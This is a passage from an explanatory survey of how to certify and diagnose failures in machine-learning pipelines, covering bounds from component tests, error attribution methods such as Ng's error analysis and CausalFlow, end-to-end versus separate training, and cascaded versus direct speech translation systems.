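A flawed simulation widens the limit in the same way. If the simulated recogniser were too good and produced only 6% hard transcripts, the gap would be 5 points instead of 3. Hamlet and colleagues' calculation with input regions requires knowing the real mix of inputs, but here it is enough to have a limit on how far the real mix is from the simulated one.

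Reeb and colleagues tested the method on eight standard engineering problems, setting the true failure rate to 1% in each. For the five problems with several components, the average bounds ranged from 7.5% to 89.5%. Only two of the 160 runs produced a bound below the true rate. Simpler methods gave much lower figures that were often wrong. When the simulated inputs differed from the real ones, a method that counted failures in the simulation and added a statistical allowance was too optimistic in 67.5% of runs. Another method, which trained a second model of each component to estimate the simulation's errors, was too optimistic in up to 75%.

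These bounds are much looser than those from direct testing. A test of 1,000 real cases would typically put an upper limit of about 1.7% on a failure rate of 1%. Reeb and colleagues accept that their bounds are too loose for safety-critical approval. They suggest using them to decide whether a design is ready for expensive real-world tests, or to check a system in which only one component has changed.

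### Why the result is only an estimate

Step 3 should cover every possible mix of real inputs, but the method searches only among different weightings of the test cases, because the engineers know how a component behaves only on inputs they have tested. If nobody tested the recogniser on children's voices, no weighting can include its failures on them. The search may then miss the true worst case, and the calculated bound may be too low.

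Reeb and colleagues prove that the bound is valid if the tested inputs cover everything that can reach each component. If a component's output varies for the same input, the engineers also need to know the full range of its outputs. These conditions are realistic for a part with a few numerical inputs, but not for a model that receives images or text. Extra test cases help only up to roughly a thousand, because the search works with pairs of cases, and a thousand cases already produce about 500,000 unknowns, which is near the practical limit.

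### Proving some cases and testing the rest

Developers can sometimes prove that a system works under certain conditions, then test only the remaining ones. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs with test results. Each component has a contract that specifies a certain output whenever the input meets a certain condition. If two contracts hold with probabilities p_1 and p_2, both hold with probability at least p_1 + p_2 − 1, as in the serial law.

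One of their examples is automatic emergency braking. The car has three distance sensors: a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned model. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. When both guarantees apply, two readings are accurate, so the median is too, regardless of the camera's reading.

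These conditions covered 35% of the simulated scenes, so the tool tested only the other 65%. After eight hours, it certified that the car would keep its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% when the same time went into testing the whole system. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in the wind, proofs covered 53% of the scenes. Simulating only the other 47% let the same computing time cover about twice as many scenes, which roughly halved the certified limit on the failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

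The proofs are becoming less of an obstacle. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the car's proofs by hand, but the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes. The proof checker Lean verified both sets.

The assumptions are harder to check. Vin and colleagues took the sensors' accuracy as given and assumed that full braking slows the car as required at least 99% of the time. They modeled the camera's reading as the true distance plus a small random error, so the experiment included no trained vision model. For the drone, they still had to simulate the whole system wherever the guarantees did not apply. The certificates also hold only in simulation.

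A guarantee may no longer hold when the system moves to a new environment. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address this for a vision model that feeds a controller whose behaviour is fully known. They estimate a range for the probability of each kind of vision error, then calculate the lowest probability that the system stays safe if every error rate lies within its range. In a new environment, they collect more data and calculate how likely it is that the new error rates still lie within the old ranges.

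The result combines two figures, as in "with 90% probability the old analysis still applies, and if it does, the system is safe at least 99% of the time". Wider ranges raise the first figure and lower the second. Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated car climbing a hill using a position estimated from images, and their method reliably detected when the visual conditions had changed.

### When failure takes several faults at once

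In some systems, a single fault does no harm. A car with a camera and a radar misses the vehicle in front only if both sensors miss it, and even then the miss is harmless unless that vehicle is dangerously close. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, of Mobileye, show that in such cases component tests can certify an extremely low failure rate for the whole system.

A fault is c-approximately independent of others if their occurrence makes it at most c times as likely. For independent faults, c = 1. If a failure requires T such faults at once, its probability is at most c^(T−1) times the product of their separate rates.

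Suppose three components show no faults in a million test cases. For 95% confidence in all three limits together, each fault rate is at most

4 × ln(3 / 0.05) / 1,000,000 = 0.0000164

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the faults are independent, all three occur together with a probability of at most 0.0000164³, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. A direct test would need roughly 700 trillion cases to certify the same figure.

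This gain comes from assuming that the faults are independent. If the second and third faults are each 1,000 times as likely once the earlier ones have occurred, the limit rises a million-fold, to about 4 × 10⁻⁹. If all three components fail on exactly the same cases, the second and third add no reliability, and the limit is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, almost four billion times the original figure.

The tests can't show which of these is right. To learn whether the radar tends to fail when the camera does, engineers need cases in which the camera fails, and a test without faults contains none. Suppose one scene in ten million makes all three components fail, perhaps because of an unusual kind of fog. A million test cases would have a 90% chance of including no such scene, yet the system would fail more than 20 million times as often as the certificate allows. Language models have also failed together, at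 much higher rates, and all 67 models in Chen's experiment failed the same 17 mathematics problems.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore use knowledge of the task to argue for near-independence. A vehicle directly ahead is close, so it should be easier to detect than one elsewhere in the image, and unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road. This is plausible for ordinary traffic, but an overturned lorry is hard to recognise and likely to be lying across the lane, so the argument may be weakest in the accidents that matter most.

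### Why an ordinary chain gains nothing

Multiplying the failure rates works only if every component must fail for the whole to fail. In a chain without masking, any single fault is enough, so the rates add instead. Suppose three components in a chain each pass m separate test cases without a failure. The probability of all three doing so is at most e^(−m × s), where s is the sum of their failure rates, so developers can be 95% confident that s is at most about 3/m. An end-to-end test of m cases without a failure gives the same limit.

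To certify a failure rate of one in a million, each of the three components needs three million test cases, or nine million in all, while the whole pipeline needs three million. Testing the components may still be worthwhile if their cases are much easier to obtain, or if the developers change one component and can keep the results for the other two.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reach the same conclusion about the whole driving system. They add up the failure rates of its parts, one of which prevents collisions with vehicles, another collisions with pedestrians, and so on. The total stays small only because each part fails so rarely, since it takes several faults to make a part fail.

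They also add a term for failures that happen although every part works, and give a burst tyre as an example. This term can be much larger in a pipeline of learned models, where it includes mix-ups like the one over the date "3/4". Such mix-ups can happen even when every model passes its own test, and no component test measures how often they do.

### When the whole pipeline has to be tested

The methods differ mainly in what developers have to know before they start:

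| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test | About 3/ε cases without a failure, with correct final answers | Rare failures take too many cases |
| Gong and colleagues | Numerical outputs and correct intermediate values for both models | Margins can be much too wide |
| Reeb and colleagues | A simulation of every component, measurements of each real one and a sample of real inputs | Loose limits that ignore untested inputs |
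| Vin and colleagues | Guarantees for some conditions and a realistic simulation of the rest | The guarantees or the simulation may be wrong |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | A failure that takes several nearly independent faults | A shared cause can defeat the whole argument |

Bhardwaj and colleagues use joint results from groups of components so that their certificate does not have to assume independence. They have tried it with at most four components and consider fifty infeasible.

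An end-to-end test is necessary when the correct final answer depends on something the interface leaves out. Gong and colleagues' method assumes that the correct intermediate value determines the correct final answer. This assumption is false for the sentence about the niece called Lucy, so a recogniser and a translator could both pass their tests even though the translation was based on the wrong reading. Only a test that compares the translation with the original recording would reveal the error.

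Testing the whole pipeline is also unavoidable when nobody can define a correct intermediate value, or when developers have no good reason to think the component tests resemble actual use. For moderate reliability targets it is usually the simplest option, since 299 cases are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 1%, and simulating every component would be far more work.

A small end-to-end test can expose a false assumption even when the target is so strict that a full test is impossible. Suppose the component tests imply that a speech translator fails on at most 2% of recordings, but it fails on 12 of 200 in an end-to-end test. If the 2% limit were correct, the chance of 12 or more failures would be less than 1 in 1,000. The developers would then know that at least one of their assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

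## How can a failure be traced to the component that caused it?

An end-to-end test can reveal that a pipeline fails too often, but not which component is responsible. To find out, developers can correct one component's output by hand and run the rest of the pipeline on the correction. Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this error analysis by parts. If A feeds B and B feeds C, the procedure for each failure is:

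1. Replace A's output with a correct one and run B and C. If the final output is now right, blame A.
2. Otherwise, replace B's output with a correct one and run C. If the final output is now right, blame B.
3. Otherwise, blame C.

Suppose a speaker says "the weather in Palencia" and the German translation is about ether. A person types the correct transcript and gives it to the translator. If the German is now right, the developers attribute the failure to the recogniser, and if it is still wrong, to the translator. After testing about a hundred failures this way, they know which component causes most of them. In Ng's example, one model crops photos to show just the cat, and another decides whether the cat is Siamese. If 90 of 100 failures trace back to the cropping model, the team should work on that model first, and they already have 90 examples to study.

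Some cases are ambiguous. If the cropping model cuts off half the cat, a skilled person might still recognise the breed, so both models could have done better. Likewise, if the recogniser outputs "the whether in Palencia", a good translator would guess that the speaker meant "weather". Either a correct transcript or a better translator would have prevented the failure, but the procedure attributes it to the recogniser because it tests the recogniser first.

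In other cases, neither repair is enough by itself. Suppose the transcript names the wrong town and the translator also mistranslates an idiom in the same sentence. The procedure attributes the failure to the translator because the idiom is still wrong after someone corrects the transcript, even though a perfect translator working from the original transcript would still have named the wrong town.

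Developers can separate these cases with a second test, in which a bilingual person translates the recogniser's actual transcript without hearing the recording. This shows what a perfect translator could have done. Suppose 100 failures divide as follows:

| Would a correct transcript alone prevent it? | Would a perfect translator alone prevent it? | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 40 |
| No | Yes | 25 |
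| Yes | Yes | 20 |
| No | No, it takes both | 15 |

Ng's procedure attributes 60 of the 100 failures to the recogniser and the other 40 to the translator. A perfect recogniser alone would prevent 60 failures, a perfect translator alone would prevent 45, and the two together would prevent all 100. The separate gains add up to 105 because they count twice the 20 failures that either perfect component would prevent, and leave out the 15 that would be prevented only if both were perfect.

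Some failures would remain after both repairs. The sentence about the niece called Lucy can be mistranslated even with a perfect transcript and a translator as good as any human reader, and the procedure would attribute the error to the translator by default. Ng's remedy is to compare each component with a person who receives the same input. If every component does as well as that person, but the whole pipeline does much worse than someone with the original input, the design is at fault. For example, a car's path planner may need the positions of lane markings, which no upstream model reports.

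The order of testing can also affect the result when two components work side by side. If a car swerves because its car detector and pedestrian detector both made errors, and correcting either one would have prevented the swerve, developers will blame whichever detector they test first. Ng expects such differences to be slight, which is reasonable if there are few ambiguous cases.

### Corrections by hand in a captioning system

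Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tested corrections on a whole sample of inputs, including those the system already handled well. Their system wrote captions for photos with three separately trained models:

- The visual detector listed the words that seemed to fit the photo, from a vocabulary of 1,000, with a score for each.
- The language model wrote the 500 likeliest captions from those words, without access to the photo.
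- The reranker compared the captions with the photo and chose the best.

They hired online workers to rate the captions for 1,000 photos, and the workers found 57.8% satisfactory. Workers then corrected the components' outputs. For the detector, they added and removed objects and activities. For the language model, they removed captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. After each correction, Nushi and colleagues ran the rest of the system and had workers rate the new captions:

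| Correction | Satisfactory captions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% | +11.3 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% | −0.7 |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% | +10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | +1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | +15.8 |
| All three components | 86.9% | +29.1 |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The drop of seven photos in 1,000 could be chance, but in some cases the language model could not fit the correct activity into a sensible sentence and produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office".

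Correcting an object could backfire too. In a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly reported a computer. When workers deleted that word, the caption got worse. The language model considered a teddy bear with glasses unlikely, so it wrote about a person instead. The detector had made a real error, but correcting it was the wrong repair for this system. (This was not a self-defeating improvement in the strict sense, because nobody retrained the language model on the corrected lists.)

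Many improvements to the detector did not lead to better captions because the language model failed to use them, although the system's designers had expected these improvements to help most. For one photo, the original and corrected lists both contained the word "horse", but none of the captions described the unusual scene. The reranker often had a better caption available but did not select it. The workers' choice differed from the reranker's for 76.9% of the photos.

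In one image captioning system, all three models contributed to a caption mentioning a blender that wasn't in the photo. The detector listed the word with a low score, the language model used it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence. Nushi and colleagues found that the reranker often chose captions containing low-scored words, and they suggest giving more weight to how well a caption matches the photo.

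The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, slightly less than the joint gain of 29.1. The difference is only 16 photos and could be noise in the ratings, but the close match doesn't mean the components work independently. The reranker can only choose among the captions it receives, and for 19.2% of the photos most workers found no good caption in its top ten. Correcting the reranker alone could satisfy people on at most about 80.8% of the photos. All three corrections together reached 86.9%, so the earlier ones must have supplied good captions that were missing before. For other photos, correcting either the detector or the reranker was presumably enough, and the sum counts those photos twice, so the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

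These figures are a better guide to the reranker and the detector than to the language model. Workers could only delete the language model's captions, so the gain of 1.5 points is weak evidence of how much a model that wrote better captions would help. Nushi and colleagues recommend a more capable language model, since without one the detector's improvements are partly lost. The reranker's gain is close to the most that any reranker could achieve, because people chose the captions that other people then rated.

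The complete set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850, about half of it for the language model. The method also requires outputs that people can read and correct, so it can't be used where components pass each other lists of learned numbers.

### Scoring components without correct answers

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) proposes a method that needs no human corrections. It runs a system on an image, adds an effect such as fog, blur or noise, and runs the system again. For each component, the tester specifies what should stay the same. An object detector, for instance, must not report new objects in the altered image. Objects it still finds must keep their labels, and their new outlines must overlap the old ones by more than 90%. A component deviates if it breaks any of its rules, and the system counts as failing if any component deviates.

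The failure contribution of component i is

FC_i = (failed cases in which component i deviates) / (all failed cases)

and its share of the blame among m components is

α_i = FC_i / (FC_1 + … + FC_m)

Suppose a tester adds noise to 100 recordings, and this changes the transcript in all 100 cases and the German translation in 80. The failure contributions are 1 for the recogniser and 0.8 for the translator, so 56% of the failures are attributed to the recogniser and 44% to the translator. But if the translator always gives the same output for the same text, the translation can change only when the transcript does, so all 80 changes began with the recogniser.

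The procedure also assigns some blame to a component that runs on only one of the two images. In the railway inspection system used as the main test, a classifier reads speed signs only when the object detector reports one. If fog hides a sign from the detector, the classifier gets part of the blame even though it did not run on the foggy image.

The railway system had one detector and five classifiers, but only two of the classifiers ran during the test. The detector scored highest for all ten kinds of image damage that Chowdhury and D'Souza report. In fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the signal classifier 0.10. The scores for each kind of damage should add up to 1 under the formula, but the printed scores add up to between about 0.1 and 1.05, so at best only their order is informative.

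The method was also tested on two systems that were not chains. For three image classifiers that vote on the answer, it overestimated each one's accuracy by 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points. It also picked the wrong classifier as the least accurate, though the two least accurate were almost equal. For a program that reads text in photos, it measured how often the program could still read the text after the image was changed. That program has only one component, so there was no need to work out which component caused a failure.

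Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not cause. The method also misses any component that makes the same mistake both times. But it can cheaply test thousands of inputs, which may help a team decide where to spend money on human corrections.

### Replacing one step and rerunning the rest

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, go back to replacing outputs, but have a language model write the corrections. They apply the method to agents, in which a language model works through a task in many steps, such as calculations or web searches. For each step of a failed run except the last, the correcting model proposes K replacements, and the system carries out the later steps again after each one. The causal responsibility score of step s_i is

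CRS(s_i) = 1 if at least one of the K replacements turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise

Bonagiri and colleagues use K = 3. Unlike Ng's procedure, this one doesn't stop at the first successful repair, so several steps can score 1. If more than one replacement works for a step, they keep the one with the highest minimality,

(m / L) × (1 − d / (2 × L))

where L is the length of the longer version in tokens, d is the difference in length, and m is the number of tokens that match at the same position. Changing one token in ten gives a score of 0.9. The formula is harsh on insertions, since one extra word at the start shifts everything after it and can reduce the score to zero.

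They tested four kinds of task:

| Task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
| Short Python programs | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| Questions that need web searches | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| Medical questions that need browsing | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |
| All | 1,299 | 555 (42.7%) |

A simpler method, in which the model criticises its answer and rewrites it, repaired 80.3% of the failed programs, nearly twice as many as CausalFlow, but made larger changes. On the other tasks, it repaired between 2.9% and 16.7% of failures. CausalFlow had no net benefit in arithmetic. Requiring the agent to record its steps in a fixed format lowered its accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only restored it to 88.1%.

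A successful repair is weaker evidence that the repaired step caused the failure, because the correcting model could see the right final answer. Its instructions were not to use the answer directly, but when the answer was hidden, the success rate fell by 21 percentage points on the web-search questions and 6 on the medical ones. A model that can see the answer may be able to work it into a step that had no error. For these two tasks, Bonagiri and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the repaired run would succeed, rather than rerunning the later steps. They checked 30 repairs from each task by hand and confirmed about 91% of the web-search repairs and 86% of the medical ones.

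A step can also look responsible by chance. Suppose rerunning the later steps with nothing replaced would succeed 30% of the time. In three attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so most steps would score 1 whether or not they were at fault. To rule this out, developers have to compare the repaired runs with unchanged reruns.

The rerun also has to start from the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them. With a tool failure rate of 20%, the restored runs differed from the original in 20 of 24 cases, although the saved data were identical. The saved state left out the position of the random-number generator, and adding it removed every difference.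 The restored copies all agreed with each other, so comparing only them would not have revealed the problem. The same problem affects language models that choose their words partly at random, but not a recogniser and translator that always give the same output for the same input.

### How often language models find the faulty step

Reruns take a lot of compute, so developers often ask a language model to read the record of a failed run and identify the faulty step. The best-known benchmark for this task, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In each run, human annotators marked the earliest step whose correction would have led to success, which is essentially the same criterion as Ng's rule.

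*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well recent models name the agent and step that caused a failure. On short runs, which average nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra did best, naming the right step 52.4% of the time. On long runs, which average 29 steps, Opus 4.8 did best, with 39.3%. Naming the right agent was easier, and Opus 5 did so in 66.7% of the short runs and 82.1% of the long ones. Judging by the percentages, the test probably included only 28 long runs, so a difference of one or two places in the ranking means little.

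When each component in a pipeline runs only once, identifying the agent at fault is the same as identifying the step at fault. There are also fewer wrong answers to choose from in a pipeline with three or four stages than in a run with 29 steps, so these figures may understate how well a model would do on such a pipeline.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the internal activity of small models often contained more information than their answers did. A simple classifier applied to the internal activity of Qwen 7B found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time.

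Rerunning a task can help find the step that caused a failure, but it uses more tokens. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a method that replays each task many times with its own method, which only reads the record of a run and works out which steps depend on which. In the long runs, the replay method found the right step 41.4% of the time. The paper's own method found it 29.3% of the time but used about an eighth as many tokens.

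Better records also make failures easier to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures and recorded each component's inputs and outputs. Their best method that didn't rerun anything found the right step 30% of the time with the full records, but only 17% of the time without the inputs and the system's settings. A team that wants to trace failures should therefore save what passes through every interface.

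Tracing a failure is difficult partly because people disagree about which component is at fault. Chen and colleagues blame a later component if its job was to catch the error and it didn't. Suppose a speech pipeline includes a model that corrects transcripts, and it leaves the recogniser's mistaken "ether" unchanged. Under their rule the fault lies with the correcting model rather than the recogniser, which Ng's procedure would identify. Even with a written rule, the annotators' agreement on which step was at fault was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this disagreement by collecting several annotators' answers and reasons for each failure instead of a single verdict.

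Models trained for the task can score higher. The model in *ASCon* (2026) named the right agent in 81.6% of cases and the right step in 63.9%. But a high score may come from clues that have nothing to do with tracing errors. The benchmark *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each created by inserting an error into a successful run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that for two of the benchmark's systems, a simple classifier could pick out the inserted error in 95% to 100% of runs. The classifier looked only at the words of one step at a time, so it could not have checked whether a step contradicted earlier ones.

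On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the errors agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the agents' own. A team choosing a tool to diagnose its pipeline should test it on real failures.

### Where the error began and what to improve

Developers may want to know where the first error occurred, which repair would have prevented the failure, or which component is worth improving, and each question can have a different answer.

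Suppose the recogniser drops a comma, the translator still produces good German, and the speech generator then mispronounces "Palencia". The recogniser made the first error, but the translator masked it, and only a better speech generator would have prevented the failure. Checking each output against a correct one would reveal the missing comma, but only a rerun with the comma restored would show that it made no difference.

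The choice of which component to improve depends on how well the available replacements work, as well as on which repairs would have prevented past failures. In the example with 100 failures, the recogniser made an error in at least 75, and correct transcripts alone would have prevented 60, but no available recogniser is perfect. Suppose the best one would prevent 15 of the failures and spoil 5 recordings that the pipeline now handles well, while a new translator would prevent 20 and spoil 4. At the same price, the translator is the better purchase, with a net gain of 16 recordings instead of 10.

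Analyzing only the failures can't show which successful recordings an upgrade would make worse. Nushi and colleagues could measure such losses because they rated all 1,000 photos before and after each correction, and they found that some satisfactory captions got slightly worse. They also suggest applying only some of the human corrections, to imitate an improved but imperfect component. A speech team could do this by correcting a random quarter of the flawed transcripts. The result would be only a rough forecast, because real upgrades tend to fix the easier errors first.

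## Is a system trained as a whole more reliable than a chain?

Developers can avoid several of the problems described so far by training all the parts together on the error of the final output, instead of tracing failures to one component and improving it. The translating part then learns from what the recognising part sends it, so there is no interface shift as long as the recordings in use resemble those in training. The system doesn't have to reduce a recording to one transcript, because the parts can exchange lists of numbers that also carry tone of voice or doubt between two words. End-to-end training adjusts every part to improve the translation, so it corrects a missing "not" more strongly than a missing "the".

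With separate training, each component learns from the right answer to its own step, and developers can use data that exist only for that step. This matters a lot in speech translation. IWSLT, an annual conference that runs a speech translation competition, limits the training data in one category of entries. For English to Japanese, its *Offline ST track* (2026) lists one collection of recordings paired with translations, four other collections of English speech and five of translated text.

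A chain also produces intermediate outputs that people can inspect. *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (2026) describes a chain built partly so that recognition and translation could be assessed separately.

### When the final answer teaches too little

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, compared training a network with and without the correct answers for its intermediate step. Each input was a set of small images, each containing one straight line. The network had to report whether the number of lines sloping downwards was even or odd. Its first part scored each image, and its second part combined the scores.

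Training on the final answer alone worked with one or two images but failed completely with three or more, even after 20,000 training steps. When the researchers also trained the first part of the network on the slope of each line, the network learned the task within 2,500 steps for every set size they tried. The network's design was the same in both cases, so the training caused the failure, not a lack of capacity.

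The final answer provides very little information about any one image until the network can already identify the slopes in the others. Suppose the network gets each slope right 55% of the time, where chance is 50%, and its errors are independent. If it works out one slope from the final answer and its guesses about the other images, it will be right 55% of the time with two images, 50.5% with three and 50.05% with four. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved for a simplified version of the task that the useful part of the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of images. In the real network, with three or more images, it was so small that rounding errors could hide it.

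Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, found a similar problem with an even simpler task. He stacked networks of 94 parameters, each of which only had to pass on one of ten numbers unchanged. Training one was easy, but each added network increased the effort about tenfold, so training four together takes about 1,000 times as much effort as training one. Training four separately should take about four times as much. With five networks stacked, eight of ten attempts were still unfinished after a billion gradient calculations.

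He then placed the same small networks on top of a network that read handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy when trained alone. With two added, only three of ten attempts produced a system that could recognise all ten digits. With four, none of the layers learned anything. Starting from a digit reader with well-tuned filters did not help, presumably because the networks above it were still random and passed back no useful signal.

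Both experiments are nearly a decade old and used very small networks, and developers have since trained far larger systems end to end. The tasks were also unusually harsh. In the task with the sloping lines, getting one more slope right barely helps until the others are right too. In speech translation, one more correct word usually improves the translation a little, so the final error guides training better from the start. Glasmachers presented his claim about the limits of end-to-end training as unproven.

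The line experiment is also weaker evidence for separate training than it first appears. In the successful version, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained the system using both the errors on the single images and the error on the final answer. It succeeded because it had the correct answers to the intermediate step, which a jointly trained system can also use.

### How much the intermediate answers save

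In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) calculated how many training examples a system needs with and without the intermediate answers. They studied a model that applies the same function T times, as a language model does when it adds tokens one at a time. They measured the function's capacity by its VC dimension, V, which is the largest number of inputs for which the function can be made to give every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

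If the training data contain only final answers, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to T × V, where T is the number of steps. If the data contain every step, it grows only in proportion to V × log T. For 1,000 steps, ignoring constants, V is multiplied by 1,000 in the first case and by about 10 in the second.

The difference arises because final answers alone don't show the intermediate steps. With every step visible, m examples provide m × T inputs, each with the right next output. With only final answers, if each step has two possible outputs, there can be nearly 2^T possible intermediate strings for every example. The data needed grow with the logarithm of these numbers, which is where log T and T come from.

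This saving depends on using the same function at every step. Foster and colleagues' result on imitation learning had the same condition. A recogniser, a punctuation model and a translator do different jobs with different parameters, so each needs its own data, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages whether or not the intermediate answers are available. Most pipelines have only a few stages, so the difference between T and log T would be small. Joshi and colleagues also found cases where the intermediate answers save no data. If there are only finitely many functions to choose from, the number of examples that suffices depends on the logarithm of the number of functions, not on T.

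The computation saved by seeing the intermediate steps does carry over to pipelines. Joshi and colleagues showed that, for one simple class of functions, a computer can efficiently find a function that fits all the visible steps. If certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can learn this class from the final answers alone. They note that this saving does not require the same function at every step.

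In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved a related result for neural networks. Given enough intermediate answers, a simple network can learn any task that a computer can solve efficiently, including some that it could not learn from final answers alone. They also cite an experiment in which a language model added eight-digit numbers with about 35% accuracy without intermediate calculations and over 99% with them. In their setting, one model writes out all the steps, and its final error rate is at most the sum of its error rates on the steps, as in the serial law.

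Learning the steps can also be harder than learning the whole task. In a counterexample by Joshi and colleagues, a function runs twice. Its first output is an arbitrary yes or no for each of D inputs, and its second output is always "no", so a learner can get the final answer right without seeing any examples. To get the first step right, it has to learn all D answers separately. For any learning method given fewer than D/2 examples, there is some mix of inputs on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of 25% or more.

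A pipeline can require a component to preserve distinctions that the final output does not need. Suppose a call centre only wants to know whether a caller is speaking English or German. A system trained as a whole to identify the language can ignore most of what the caller says, but a chain that starts with a full transcript needs a recogniser that can spell surnames and product names.

### Chains and direct models in speech translation

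IWSLT counts a system as end-to-end only if its parts don't exchange words or other discrete symbols and its developers trained every part it uses on the whole task. Researchers usually call such systems direct models. A newer type, the SpeechLLM, connects a large language model to a speech encoder, which turns sound into lists of numbers.

Papi and colleagues compared 12 chains, 4 direct models and 6 SpeechLLMs on 13 language pairs. The chains were the most reliable overall. The newest SpeechLLMs matched or beat them in some conditions, and the direct models without a large language model did worse than either. The table shows automatic quality scores for five of the systems, with higher scores being better:

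| System | Clean speech, from English | Clean speech, into English | Online videos, from English | Mixed-language speech, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Aya (chain) | 93.2 | 92.6 | 66.2 | 90.2 |
| Seamless + Aya (chain) | 93.2 | 91.1 | 36.6 | 86.6 |
| Seamless alone (direct) | 88.6 | 88.3 | 26.6 | 85.5 |
| Voxtral (SpeechLLM) | 94.7 | 91.8 | 65.2 | 91.9 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (SpeechLLM) | 71.0 | 88.1 | 39.8 | 86.5 |

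The choice of parts mattered more than the type of system. On the online videos, the two chains used the same translator, Aya, but the one that used Whisper for recognition scored almost 30 points higher than the one that used Seamless. Voxtral, a SpeechLLM, scored one point below the better chain, and the other SpeechLLM in the table scored 26 points below it.

The results on noisy audio are mixed. Slator's *Cascades Still Outperform SpeechLLMs in Translation, Study Finds*, a trade-press report on this comparison, describes SpeechLLMs as more robust to noise. In a chain, the translator has no access to the recording, so it may pass on or even amplify the recogniser's errors. But the best chains did slightly better than Voxtral on the online videos, which also contained background noise.

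The kind of noise made a large difference too. When Papi and colleagues added a babble of voices to clean recordings, Whisper and Aya lost 51.3% of their score in translations from English, compared with 8.1% for ambient noise.

Access to the recording is not enough to make a system robust. With the babble, Seamless lost 58.9% of its score when it translated the speech directly. When Seamless only transcribed the speech and Aya translated the transcript, the chain lost 55.0%. The gap was much larger on recordings with artificial stutters and repetitions, where Seamless alone lost 44.7% and the chain lost 14.5%.

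SpeechLLMs seemed to have a clearer advantage with dialects. Voxtral's score was 17.8% lower for Mandarin dialects than for Standard Mandarin, while the chains' scores were between 32% and 49% lower. (A small drop is not always a good sign, because a system can also do badly on both.)

Other evaluations also give mixed results:

- **The same speech models in both roles.** *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) used three speech models first as direct translators and then as recognisers in front of a separate translator. The chains generally did better.
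- **Telephone conversations with many hesitations.** Züfle and colleagues found that chains led among the open systems, but that commercial systems scored highest overall. The commercial models translated automatic transcripts better than human ones in all eight languages, possibly because the recogniser had left out some of the hesitations.
- **Live translation.** In *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026), a direct model beat the competition organisers' chain from English into German and Italian, with the same delay or less. The organisers' chain was a baseline, though, and not the best chain available.
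- **Spoken output.** In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), a SpeechLLM scored 0.880 for the quality of its text, just ahead of two chains with 0.861 and 0.852. Direct systems also sounded much more natural when they translated out of English, with scores of 4.32 and 3.65 against 2.66 and 2.41 for the chains.

In that last benchmark, one chain broke down in Spanish, French and Italian because one of its models kept repeating the same phrases. A SpeechLLM that generates text can get stuck in the same way, although the researchers present this as a weakness of chains because later stages inherit the error. Averaging the results over all languages would have hidden that the chain failed in only a few of them.

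None of these comparisons isolates the effect of joint training. The chains that used Seamless as a recogniser also had a large language model, trained on far more text, which Seamless alone lacked. Being able to use such a model is an advantage of chains, so the comparison is fair for a developer choosing a system today, but it does not show which kind of training would work better with the same parts and data. Papi and colleagues conclude that good speech translation needs a large language model, either in a pipeline or inside a single model.

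### What driving can add

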